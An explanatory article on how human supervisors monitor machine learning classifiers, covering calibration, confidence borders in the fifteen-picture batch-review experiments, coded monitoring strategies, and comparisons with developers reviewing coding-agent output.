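# How people monitor a machine learning classifier that they supervise

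## The task of supervising a classifier

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into a fixed set of categories. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a forum message "needs moderation" or "fine". A machine learning classifier gets its sorting rule from examples. Its developers give it thousands of items that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. Some of its labels on new items will still be wrong, so organisations often have a person, called the supervisor, check them. The supervisor overrides the classifier by replacing its label with their own.

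Supervising a classifier is a small part of what lawyers and researchers call human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate work in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its operation or output creates a risk. Some oversight is slow, as when developers follow a system's performance over weeks and retrain it, or when compliance officers enforce rules. Some happens in real time, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. Supervising a classifier is about the simplest form of real-time oversight, because each label is right or wrong and the supervisor either changes it or leaves it as it is.

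### Stated confidence and calibration

Most image classifiers are neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic whose settings are adjusted during training. For each picture, the network computes a raw score for every category. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a network with only two categories computes a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Since e² is about 7.4 and e⁰ is 1, "cat" gets 7.4/8.4, or 0.88, and "dog" gets 0.12. The category with the largest share becomes the label, and that share is the classifier's stated confidence, here 88%. A supervisor may see the number itself or a coarser signal, such as a coloured border.

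Nothing in that arithmetic makes the classifier right 88% of the time. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the usual illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the classifier is overconfident; if 95 are, it is underconfident. In symbols, perfect calibration means

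P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the classifier's label, Y the true one and P̂ the stated confidence.

Calibration describes the average over many items with the same stated confidence, not any single item, as ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains. If a perfectly calibrated classifier assigns 90% confidence to 100 labels, about ten are wrong, and a supervisor can't tell which ten from the stated confidence. A classifier that is right on 80% of items and assigns 80% confidence to every one is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a supervisor decide which items to check first.

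Guo and colleagues became the standard reference because they found that the networks of their day were overconfident. Research from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-category tasks. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one of a 2016 design, on a standard collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new network was more accurate, but its confidence ran well above its accuracy. They suggested an explanation, without claiming to have proved the cause. Training reduces a penalty that depends on how large a share the network gives to the correct category. Once a big network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still lower the penalty by pushing those shares closer to 1. The network then gives high shares on new pictures too, where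 its labels are less often right.

They also popularised temperature scaling, a fix that takes little computation. Developers divide all the raw scores by one number, chosen using labelled pictures kept out of training. With a divisor of 2, the 88% cat above becomes a 73% cat. The label stays the same because the order of the scores does not change.

The 2017 finding that neural networks are overconfident does not hold for all newer networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that the leading networks of its time were already better calibrated, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image networks are underconfident on familiar kinds of pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of its test pictures correctly, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 9.4 percentage points on average,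 mostly because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling cut the gap to 1.6 points. Overconfidence therefore varies with the network and the pictures, and a supervisor cannot assume it of the classifier at hand.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar items

Classifiers still have trouble with items unlike anything in their training examples. If the cat-and-dog network is shown a squirrel, it cannot answer "neither", because the shares must still add up to one. If the squirrel's fur and ears happen to raise the score for "cat", the network answers "cat", possibly with high confidence. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, trace this to a closed-world assumption, meaning that standard classifiers operate as if the training examples had covered every category.

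Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured this effect in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories, then ran it on pictures of house numbers, for which every available label is wrong. Its average confidence was 80%, compared with 95% on photographs of the kind it was trained on. They also proved that for a very common family of networks, moving far enough from the training data in almost any direction drives the confidence towards 100%. This happens because, far from the training data, the gap between the scores grows roughly in proportion to the distance. In the cat-and-dog example, doubling the distance turns a lead of 2 for "cat" into a lead of about 4, and doubling it again gives about 8. Softmax converts leads of 4 and 8 into confidences of 98%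 and 99.97%. The proof does not apply directly to real pictures, because pixel brightness is limited, so the house-number result is more informative for a supervisor.

Temperature scaling does not solve this, since developers tune it on familiar pictures. Every recalibration method that Hekler and colleagues tried made one of the newer networks worse calibrated on the most heavily corrupted pictures. Classifiers also make confident errors on familiar categories. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020), applied temperature scaling to all their classifiers before searching for such errors, so that any they found would be systematic mistakes rather than a by-product of poor calibration.

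Another remedy is to change how the network is trained. Developers add pictures that belong to none of the categories and adjust the penalty so that the network learns to give those pictures low confidence. Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, call a network trained this way a calibrated classification model. They call an ordinary network, which tends to show high confidence whether it is right or not, an uncalibrated one. Several experiments on supervisors compare the two.

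### Three ways to divide the work

People and classifiers share out work in at least three ways, and experiments on one of them do not automatically apply to the others.

In *batch review*, the classifier labels a whole set of items before the supervisor starts, and every label stands unless the supervisor changes it. In *case-by-case advice*, a person sees one item at a time with the classifier's suggestion and makes the decision. In *deferral*, the classifier decides the items on which it has high confidence and passes the rest to a person. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) surveys such systems and divides them more coarsely. Its "human overseeing" category includes both batch review and case-by-case advice, because in both the person sees the machine's output and can reject it. Its example is a forum moderator who reads a message together with the machine's verdict.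 Deferral falls under "learn to abstain", where either the machine or the person, but not both, decides each item.

The core experiments on monitoring use batch review, which is unusual in that a label stands if the supervisor does nothing. The supervisor therefore has to decide which labels to check, in what order, and when to stop.

When a classifier gives advice case by case, the person must rule on every item anyway, so the problem of deciding which items to look at mostly disappears. The person still has to decide how much weight to give the advice. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), for instance, studies how calibrating a classifier affects the decisions that non-experts base on its predictions, and Tatasciore et al. (2024) varied whether people saw the automation's own estimate of its accuracy on each case. Experiments like these provide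 evidence about what supervisors do once they are looking at a label, but little about whether they would have looked.

In deferral, a confidence threshold determines which cases a person sees. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis network that passes control to doctors when its confidence is low. The doctors cannot correct the network's confident errors, because those cases never reach them. A supervisor in batch review who looks only at the low-confidence labels also misses confident errors, but can still check the other labels because they are on the screen.

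### The fifteen-picture task

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the contractor DCS Corporation have used versions of one batch-review task in several experiments. The supervisor sees a page of 15 animal pictures, each with the classifier's label. A green border means a stated confidence of 80% or more, a yellow border anything below that. The supervisor can override a label by choosing another, in some versions from a drop-down menu under the picture. Time runs out after 15 to 18 seconds, and every picture left with a wrong label takes $0.25 off a bonus. The details vary:

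| | Meyers and colleagues | Harris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time per page | 15 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Pages, after two for practice | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong labels per page | 3 on average | 5 |
| Animals shown | cats and dogs | cats and dogs; for half the participants also other small mammals |
| Starting bonus | $10.00 | $5.00 |

These two experiments each had 130 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant received $3.00 plus whatever bonus they kept.

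Supervisors have 1 to 1.2 seconds per picture, including the time it takes to use the menu. In the version of Meyers and colleagues, a supervisor who never changed a label would lose about $7.50 of the $10.00. In the version of Harris and colleagues, the same supervisor would lose $6.25, which is more than the entire bonus. Harris and colleagues charge the same $0.25 for changing a right label to a wrong one, so overriding at random does not pay either.

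The border is a crude signal, because labels at 81% and 99% look identical, as do labels at 79% and 51%. The experimenters also decide which classifier a participant gets and how its errors look. Harris and colleagues gave every wrong label a yellow border and varied whether the errors fell on cats and dogs or on animals the classifier had not been trained on. Meyers and colleagues assigned each participant either a calibrated or an uncalibrated classifier. In both experiments, participants afterwards answered open questions in writing, including one about the strategies they had used to monitor the algorithm.

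### Monitoring, reliance and trust

A monitoring strategy is a rule, explicit or not, for deciding which labels to check, in what order and how closely, and when to override them. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the classifier's label stand, with or without checking it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the classifier will do its job. People confuse reliance and trust in everyday speech.

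Suppose three of the 15 labels on a page are wrong, and those three are the only ones with yellow borders. Ana looks at every picture and overrides the three wrong labels. Ben looks only at the three pictures with yellow borders, overrides their labels and waits for the time to run out. Both accept the same 12 labels, so their reliance is identical when measured by the final labels. But their monitoring strategies are very different, because Ana checked those 12 pictures before accepting the labels and Ben did not.

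How much Ana and Ben trust the classifier is also separate from how they handle its labels. Ana may think highly of it but check everything because a mistake costs her a quarter. Ben may think it is poor but correct few labels because he is slow with the menu. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Harris and colleagues had participants rate 15 statements about the classifier's trustworthiness, such as whether it performs its job well, and another ten about their willingness to rely on it in future. They separately recorded what participants did to the labels.

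On the next page, one of the three wrong labels has a green border. Ana finds it, but Ben does not. Letting a wrong label stand is over-reliance, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists among the standard criticisms of human oversight, since people who rely too heavily on a system may not notice its errors. Under-reliance is the opposite fault of overriding right labels or repeating work that needed no check. A check is unnecessary only if the supervisor already had good enough reason to expect the label to be right, given how serious an error would be. Ana's checks of the 12 right labels on the first page changed nothing, but she could not have known that beforehand, and she caught an error on the next page by checking in the same way.

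### Scoring the supervisor

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise, to describe the outcomes of supervision. The signal here is a wrong label.

| | Supervisor overrides | Supervisor lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label is wrong | hit | miss |
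| Classifier's label is right | false alarm | correct rejection |

The literature also uses "miss" and "false alarm" for the machine's own mistakes. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), a false alarm is an AI system mistaking an object for a person. Below, hits, misses and false alarms always describe the supervisor's judgments. When the menu has three entries, a hit does not guarantee a correct final label, because someone who changes a squirrel from "cat" to "dog" has spotted the error without fixing it.

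Oversight quality depends on how many of the classifier's errors the supervisor corrects, how long this takes, and how many correct labels the supervisor wrongly changes. On the page with the green error, Ben has two hits and one miss, which leaves one wrong label and costs him $0.25. A supervisor who corrects all three errors but also changes two correct labels ends up with two wrong labels and loses $0.50.

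Counting errors works here because every wrong picture carries the same penalty. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In one of their examples, a classifier searches head scans for bleeding. A miss can delay treatment for a patient with a haemorrhage, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary procedure, so a flat penalty of a quarter per error would not suit both mistakes.

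## What supervisors say they do

Trust questionnaires only let participants agree or disagree with statements that someone else wrote. To learn what people would bring up by themselves, Meyers and colleagues sorted the answers to their open questions, including one about monitoring strategies. Harris and colleagues asked a different group the same question about strategies but published only some quotations and general remarks, so most of the detail comes from Meyers and colleagues.

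### The participants and the question

Meyers and colleagues recruited 134 people who lived in the United States and had a good record on earlier paid tasks. They dropped four who failed a quiz on the instructions or never changed a label, which left 130. A little over half were men, and the average age was about 40.

Dropping people who never changed a label is a sensible guard against participants who aren't trying, but it also removes anyone who decided to leave everything to the classifier. Not checking at all therefore cannot appear as a strategy in this study. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), which sorts the ways engineering students say they verify AI answers, does have a separate category for students who say they do not check.

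Each participant was randomly assigned either the calibrated or the uncalibrated classifier. After each of the ten pages, participants learned how they had done and how much of their bonus was left. This gave them a reason to change their approach partway through, and some did.

At the end, participants answered four questions in their own words. The first three were about their interactions with the algorithm, its accuracy and its reliability. The fourth was "What strategy or strategies did you use to monitor the machine learning algorithm?" Answers had to be at least thirty characters long, so one short sentence was enough.

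### From answers to codes

The researchers used thematic analysis, in which people read a body of text, note recurring points and group them into themes. Each point gets a short name, called a code, and the full list of codes is the codebook.

Two raters read the answers in random order without knowing which classifier each participant had worked with. Each wrote brief descriptions of recurring points, and the two merged their lists into a first codebook. A third rater, a specialist in human factors psychology, judged whether the groupings made sense. The first two raters then marked every code that applied to each answer. They compared their totals for each code, returned to the individual answers where they disagreed, and let the third rater break ties.

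As a further check, four raters, including the specialist, each coded the answers to two of the four questions. For every major group of codes except the miscellaneous one, agreement was above 75% on at least one question. Meyers and colleagues call this moderate reliability, which may be generous. A group could exceed 75% on the accuracy question and fall below it on the strategy question. Raw agreement is also easy to reach when a code is rare. If two raters each marked a random tenth of the answers, they would both leave about 81% unmarked and both mark about 1%, so they would agree on about 82%. The published figures do not correct for chance agreement.

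### The strategy codes

Four codes are about the coloured borders: yellow, green, low confidence and high confidence. One participant who supervised the calibrated classifier said they "checked the images it was <80% confident on and corrected them as needed." This is the narrow form of confidence-first checking, in which the supervisor looks only at low-confidence labels.

Another five codes describe how people looked at the page. The broadest, "scan check", covers any mention of scanning, reviewing or double-checking. Meyers and colleagues give no example of it. They point out that it could apply both to a person scanning for yellow borders and to a person scanning every picture, so it is little evidence of which labels anyone checked.

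"Manual check of every image" is much more specific. One participant "zipped through line by line, image by image" and said there was enough time to consider each one. This participant would probably have used the confidence signal to set priorities if more labels had been wrong, so they had noticed the borders and decided they weren't needed. Others disregarded the borders, including one who "didn't pay much attention to if it was green or yellow". The raters put that answer under a trust code for people who did not use the model in the task.

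The "image" and "label" codes mark answers that focus on the picture or on the label the classifier gave it. A typical answer was "I looked at the picture and then looked at the label." The order may matter, because a person who looks at the picture first has probably recognised a cat, for example, before reading "dog" underneath.

The fifth code in this group is "pattern", which the researchers don't define or give an example of. It probably refers to a route across the page, such as row by row, because it is listed with the codes for visual scanning. It could also refer to patterns in the classifier's mistakes, in which case it would be evidence of a quite different strategy.

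The remaining codes concern change over time. "Learning" covers observing the task or the classifier and figuring out how it behaves, "strategy adjustment" covers changes of approach, and "bonus" covers mentions of the money. One participant reported "burning through my bonus" before deciding to rely on the algorithm and "just focus on the images with the yellow border." This person used at least two strategies in ten pages but had only one answer at the end in which to describe them. "Learning" has no quotation, but another answer, about accuracy, suggests what people picked up. That participant estimated that green labels were right about 95% of the time and yellow ones wrong about 95% of the time.

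Supervisors mentioned the time limit, pictures, labels, patterns, adjusting their strategy and managing their time about as often with one classifier as with the other.

### How big the differences are

People with the calibrated classifier mentioned the borders more often than the other group did, and mentioned manually checking every image less often. These were the clearest differences between the two groups, but their size is hard to determine because the published percentages are ambiguous.

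Meyers and colleagues treated a code as different if its frequency in the calibrated group was above 130% or below 70% of its frequency in the uncalibrated group. On that scale, 176% means 1.76 times as often. But they report the result for the borders as "176% more", which ordinarily means 2.76 times as often. The table shows what each reading implies.

| Code or group of codes | Published difference, calibrated group | Mentions per 100 in the uncalibrated group, if the figure is a ratio | The same, if the figure is an increase or decrease |
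|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured borders, all four codes | 176% more | 176 | 276 |
| Scan check | 144% more | 144 | 244 |
| Manual check of every image | 53% less | 53 | 47 |
| Learning | 267% more | 267 | 367 |

The figures for "more" are probably ratios. If they were increases, the cut-off would include anything above 30%, and some of the dozen or so published increases should fall between 30% and 100%, but the smallest is 144%. One of the decreases does not fit this reading. Participants with the calibrated classifier called it ready for the job "100% less often". As a ratio, that would mean no difference, but the researchers list the code among those that differ, so the figure makes sense only as a fall to zero.

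The ambiguity hardly matters for manual checking, since 53 and 47 are both about half. The ratio reading gives the smaller difference for the borders and is safer to use.

A bigger problem is that the comparison is reported without raw counts, group sizes or significance tests. Suppose each group had 65 people. If 35 people in one group and 20 in the other mentioned a yellow border, the ratio would be 175%, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. If seven and four people mentioned it, the ratio would still be 175%, but chance would produce such a gap quite often. Readers can't tell from the percentages which case is closer to the truth.

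Some counts appear to have been small. Of the 41 codes, 25 crossed the cut-off, including the code for unusable answers, such as dictionary definitions apparently pasted in by bots. The published difference for that code is 53%, the same as for manual checking. Meyers and colleagues attribute the difference in unusable answers to random error. If they are right, as they may well be, the 53% difference in manual checking needs more support than the percentage alone.

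The way the raters counted could also exaggerate the difference in border use. The totals pool the answers to all four questions, so someone who wrote about yellow borders under both accuracy and strategy could count twice, as the researchers acknowledge. The comment under accuracy might describe the classifier rather than a strategy. Someone who checked every picture could still write that "yellow labels are usually wrong." People with the uncalibrated classifier presumably also saw fewer yellow borders to write about, because it tended to show high confidence even when it was wrong.

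These problems don't justify dismissing the result. Its direction makes sense because a border is more useful when it marks the labels that are likely to be wrong, and the participant who lost money until switching to the yellow pictures gave that reason. The study is reasonable evidence that both strategies exist and weaker evidence that calibration moves people from one to the other. It provides no usable estimate of how many people use either strategy.

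The study also does not connect each person's strategy with that person's results. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues, 2024) reports scores from the same data collection and finds that participants did better with the calibrated classifier. *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds lower performance in most cases when a classifier combined high confidence with low accuracy. But these results do not show whether the people who followed the borders were the ones who did well. Finding out would require comparing strategies within each group, and the comparison would still rely on people's own accounts of their strategies, which are not always accurate.

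### What software developers report

Sorting cats from dogs for a bonus is unlike most jobs, so it helps to compare these answers with accounts from people who check AI output at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents, which are AI programs that plan a programming task and carry it out by editing files and running tools. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place in July and August 2025. The researchers picked experienced users, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the sample is narrow and cannot show how common any practice is.

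The developers described work at four stages. They set limits and wrote standing instructions before giving the agent a task, drew up a plan with it, sometimes watched it run, and reviewed the finished code. The picture task has no equivalent of the first two stages, because the classifier has labelled everything before the supervisor arrives. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that the four stages partly reflect how they ran the interviews, since they asked developers what they did before, during and after a run.

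Developers talked most about reviewing finished code, and few watched the agent while it worked. The researchers suggest this is because most of the tasks were small. One developer said a typical run took between a few dozen seconds and a minute.

Some of the review habits resemble those in the picture task. One developer checks everything because colleagues make decisions that depend on his knowing exactly what the code does: "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another developer, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy with "letting the agent just run wild." The amount of checking depended on how much harm an error would do. Participants in the picture task didn't have this reason to vary their effort, because every wrong picture cost them the same amount, a quarter.

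Developers also had no signal as convenient as a yellow border. One complained that the agent is wrong about its own reasons perhaps a tenth of the time and gives no warning: "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." They used other signals to decide where to look. Several took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct, and when a test failed, they knew which part to examine. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One gave the same instructions to two agents and felt more confident when the results agreed.

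These signals do for developers roughly what the border does for a supervisor, and they can mislead in a similar way. A test catches only the mistakes its author thought to test for, and two agents can make the same mistake. Several developers said that test results are only as reliable as the tests themselves.

In the interviews, developers also described what Dhanorkar and colleagues call eyeballing, a habit that is missing from the picture task. One developer described doing "spot checks or high-level checks" to make sure the agent had not left important files out of its analysis. Others skimmed summaries of changes or glanced over the names and inputs of new functions. Eyeballing is looser than spot-checking a page of labels, because the developer may look at a summary of everything instead of examining a sample closely.

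Some developers simply trusted the agent when the code used a language or library they did not know. The picture task cannot show what people do when they cannot judge an answer, because nearly anyone can tell a cat from a dog.

### Five strategies

The codes and the accounts from other settings can be sorted into five monitoring strategies. Meyers and colleagues do not propose this list, and some of the strategies have much better evidence than others.

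| Strategy | What the supervisor does | Related codes | Evidence from the picture task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-first checking | Checks the labels marked as unsure first, or only those | Yellow, green, low confidence, high confidence | Good |
| Complete checking | Looks at every item, whatever the classifier signals | Manual check of every image | Good |
| Own-answer comparison | Forms a label for the item, then compares it with the classifier's | Image, label | Indirect |
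| Spot-checking | Checks a sample of the labels and leaves the rest | None | None |
| Learning where the classifier fails | Looks for error patterns and checks items that fit them | Learning, strategy adjustment, perhaps pattern | Partial |

Confidence-first checking and complete checking are the best supported, because people described both plainly and in two separate experiments. Some people whom Harris and colleagues questioned said they checked the yellow pictures first, while others said they dealt only with the yellow ones and left the green ones to the classifier. The difference matters because someone who starts with yellow can still reach an error among the green pictures if time allows. Others in the same study said they checked everything, and some of them were annoyed by it. One wrote that having to check every box "defeats the purpose of the algorithm".

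The case for own-answer comparison depends on inferring more from short responses than they state. One person wrote, "I looked at the picture and then looked at the label", which fits but doesn't mention deciding on an answer in between. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* has clearer examples, as some of the engineering students solve the problem first and only then use the AI to check their solution.

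*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) used a stricter version of this method. A classifier labelled 9,600 responses from conversational AI systems, and a person relabelled about 1,440 of them without seeing the classifier's answers. The two sets of labels matched 97.2% of the time. Hiding the classifier's answers guarantees that the person's labels are independent. In the picture task, the classifier's label is on the screen from the start, so a supervisor who wants to decide independently has to avoid reading it.

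People do not always want to decide first. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed and interviewed 22 people who checked claims in news-style articles with the help of an AI tool. Thirteen of them mainly let the AI make the first assessment and then made the final judgment themselves.

The study by Meyers and colleagues has no code for spot-checking, which is unsurprising because each page holds only 15 pictures. Most people can at least glance at all of them in 15 seconds, so there is little to gain from sampling. Checking thousands of items takes a long time, and people do sample then. In *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a project that prepares recorded demonstrations for training robots, annotators inspect samples of the AI's labels and concentrate on those with low confidence or with warnings from automatic quality checks. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* selected its 1,440 responses in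 a similar way, giving priority to labels with a stated confidence below 0.70 and to groups of responses whose mix of labels looked odd beside neighbouring groups. Both projects combine sampling with confidence-first checking, but they describe planned procedures and provide no evidence that a supervisor left to choose would sample in the same way.

The evidence that people learn where the classifier fails is mixed. The "learning" code shows that people tried to work out how the classifier behaved, and participants in the study by Harris and colleagues could often name its weak spots. One wrote that it "was lost when other animals were involved." But participants had already read in the instructions that the classifier could not handle other animals, so this person may have been repeating that. One participant who saw only cats and dogs, and so had no such hint, blamed lighting, angle and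 breed, which is a guess about the cause. None of the published quotations describes someone finding an error pattern and using it to choose which pictures to check, apart from the pattern that the yellow border already revealed.

One person can use several of these strategies on the same page. A participant in Harris and colleagues' study soon noticed that the classifier was wrong only when its confidence was low. That would have justified checking only the yellow pictures, but the participant still did not trust the classifier and "ended up checking all the pictures anyway."

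## Checking where the classifier is unsure

Confidence-first checking covers two rules. A supervisor can check only the labels marked as unsure, or check those first and then the rest as time allows. In the picture task, these are the yellow-only and yellow-first rules. The border codes that Meyers and colleagues counted in written answers could reflect either rule.

The yellow-only rule depends on every wrong label having a yellow border. A supervisor who follows it will miss any error with a green border, however carefully they check the yellow ones. A yellow border on a correct label does much less harm, because it only leads to one unnecessary check.

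### Why calibration is not enough

Even a calibrated classifier is wrong on some of its confident labels, so calibration does not make that premise true. Suppose a page has ten green labels, each with a stated confidence of 95%, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten labels are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so about four in ten such pages would contain at least one wrong green label. At a stated confidence of 85%, which also gets a green border, about eight in ten would.

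The yellow-only rule works only if the classifier's wrong labels have lower stated confidence than its right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term sensitivity for a model's ability to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones, and treats it separately from calibration. One way to measure it is to repeatedly draw a right label and a wrong label at random and count how often the right one has the higher stated confidence. If ties count as half, a perfect ranking scores 100% and confidence unrelated to whether a label is right scores 50%.

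A classifier can do well on one property and badly on the other. For example, one that assigns 70% to every right label and 55% to every wrong one has perfect ranking but poor calibration, because the labels at 70% are always right. With a cut-off at 80%, every border on the page is yellow and the supervisor learns nothing from them. Lowering the cut-off to 60% would completely separate the right labels from the wrong ones. So the supervisor depends on whoever chose the cut-off as well as whoever trained the network.

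Recalibration can move labels across the cut-off, but it does little to fix a bad ranking. Platt scaling, a common method, passes every score through one fitted S-shaped curve. Because the curve always rises, a wrong label that scored higher than a right one still scores higher afterwards. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, better sensitivity usually requires changing the network's design or training.

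### When the borders hide most of the errors

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Algorithms of Varying Transparency on Performance Outcomes* (2024), an earlier experiment by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, tested supervisors with good and bad borders, with 23 participants and four classifiers. On each page of 15 pictures, a classifier labelled either 14 or 10 correctly, and either one or five of the labels had a yellow border.

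The table shows how a supervisor who follows the yellow-only rule would do with each classifier. It assumes that as many wrong labels as possible have yellow borders, that the supervisor corrects every error they look at, and that a wrong label costs $0.25, as in the 2025 version of the task.

| Classifier | Wrong labels per page | Yellow borders per page | Right labels checked | Errors missed | Cost per page |
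|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy, high confidence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| High accuracy, low confidence | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | $0 |
| Low accuracy, low confidence | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Low accuracy, high confidence | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | $1.00 |

A supervisor who follows the yellow-only rule misses no errors with three of the classifiers, but misses four on every page with the fourth. Over five pages, those errors cost $5.00, the whole starting bonus. A supervisor who never used the menu would also end up with no bonus.

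The yellow-only supervisor can't notice this from the page. The two high-confidence classifiers each produce 14 green borders and one yellow one, and the yellow label is wrong in both cases. Every check the supervisor makes confirms that yellow means wrong. The classifiers differ only in their green labels, which the supervisor doesn't look at. Feedback after each page would reveal the problem, but in the 2025 version participants reviewed their performance only after the last page.

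The yellow-first rule leaves far fewer errors uncorrected. Suppose, using made-up speeds, that looking at a picture takes 0.8 seconds, correcting it takes another 2, and the page lasts 18 seconds. With the low-accuracy, low-confidence classifier, the supervisor corrects all five errors in the first 14 seconds. With the low-accuracy, high-confidence classifier, the one yellow picture takes 2.8 seconds. The 14 green ones would take another 19.2, but only 15.2 remain, so the supervisor gets through about 11 of them and finds about three of their four errors. That leaves about one error a page, compared with four under the yellow-only rule.

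Harris and colleagues, summarizing the 2024 experiment and its follow-up work, write that the combination of low accuracy and high confidence led to the lowest task performance and the longest decision times. People responded faster when confidence and accuracy matched. The effect of accuracy on both performance and decision time depended on confidence. When participants described their strategies in writing, they most often mentioned checking the yellow borders first.

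These results don't show which rule people followed, because either rule would produce lower scores and slower corrections. In the made-up example above, a yellow-first supervisor also does worst with the low-accuracy, high-confidence classifier, because the borders no longer help them find errors quickly. The experiment is also weak evidence on its own, because it had only 23 participants and a programming fault affected the low-accuracy, high-confidence condition, where the two rules differ.

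The follow-up by Capiola and colleagues makes the basic pattern more believable. Each participant worked with classifiers that differed in accuracy and confidence, so the researchers could compare each person's results across them. The effect of accuracy again depended on confidence. In most comparisons, participants performed worse, took longer, trusted the classifier less and rated it less trustworthy when it combined high confidence with low accuracy. Harris and colleagues note in describing this work that confidence mattered less when accuracy was high. This would be expected if there were few errors that the borders could cause participants to miss.

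Participants may have reported lower trust because they found the green errors while working, which a supervisor who checked only yellow pictures could not do. Their bonuses could also have affected the ratings. In the 2025 version of the task, people saw their final bonus before they filled in the trust questionnaire. If the follow-up used the same order, a disappointing bonus could have lowered trust even if no one looked at a green picture.

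### Better rankings and better numbers

If the yellow-only rule needs a good ranking, a classifier with a better ranking should be easier to supervise, even if it is no more accurate. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of one image classifier, each right on 80% of pictures. The first version used the ordinary softmax share as its stated confidence. The second used the output of a separate network, trained to output 1 when the classifier's label was correct and 0 when it was wrong. The softmax shares for right and wrong labels overlapped a good deal, while the separate network's scores were close to 1 for most right labels and close to 0 for most wrong ones.

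Participants saw 50 pictures in each session, one at a time. Each picture came with a message, either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and participants had five seconds to decide whether to supply a label. They could not see the classifier's label until afterwards, so they had to decide based on the message and how hard the picture looked. The message therefore served much the same purpose as a yellow border.

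In the first of two rounds, the program sent a request whenever stated confidence fell below a threshold, which started at 50%. It lowered the threshold by five percentage points when a participant ignored a request, and raised it by five when a participant stepped in without being asked. This adjusted the number of requests to each participant, much like moving the cut-off between yellow and green during the task.

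The classifier labelled 50 pictures per session with 80% accuracy, so about ten labels were wrong. Participants let an average of 4.75 wrong labels through with the softmax version and 2.37 with the other version. With the other version, they also stepped in less often when the classifier would have been right, 4.1 times instead of 9.37. Final accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, and trust went up by about a third, although the classifier itself was no more accurate. Warmsley and colleagues also report improvements in reliance, accuracy and trust in the second round, in which a trained model replaced the threshold rule.

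The experiment had only eight people in each round, all of them engineers or scientists who worked at the laboratory that ran it and had experience with AI. Its scoring also encouraged people to follow the messages, because a participant who stepped in unnecessarily scored zero for that picture, the same as one who let an error through. In the fifteen-picture task, looking at a correct label has no penalty except the time it takes, so supervisors have less reason to leave alone the labels the classifier is confident about.

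Nizri and colleagues found that calibration alone barely changed what people did. They ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In one, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acting as loan officers read a borrower's details, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw a predicted chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating. Everyone worked through 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

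The researchers recalibrated the predictions with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency shrank from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 on the rain data, and from about 6 to less than 1 on the loan data. Each person's ratings correlated with the predictions about as closely with the calibrated model as with the uncalibrated one. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly either.

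This result can be reconciled with the previous experiment. Warmsley and colleagues gave people a signal that separated right labels from wrong ones much better, whereas Nizri and colleagues changed the numbers modestly and kept the predictions in essentially the same order. A person who sees 20 forecasts would have trouble noticing that the ones marked 80% come true slightly less than 80% of the time. Calibration might matter more where the original numbers are further off, as with a classifier that assigns high confidence to nearly everything.

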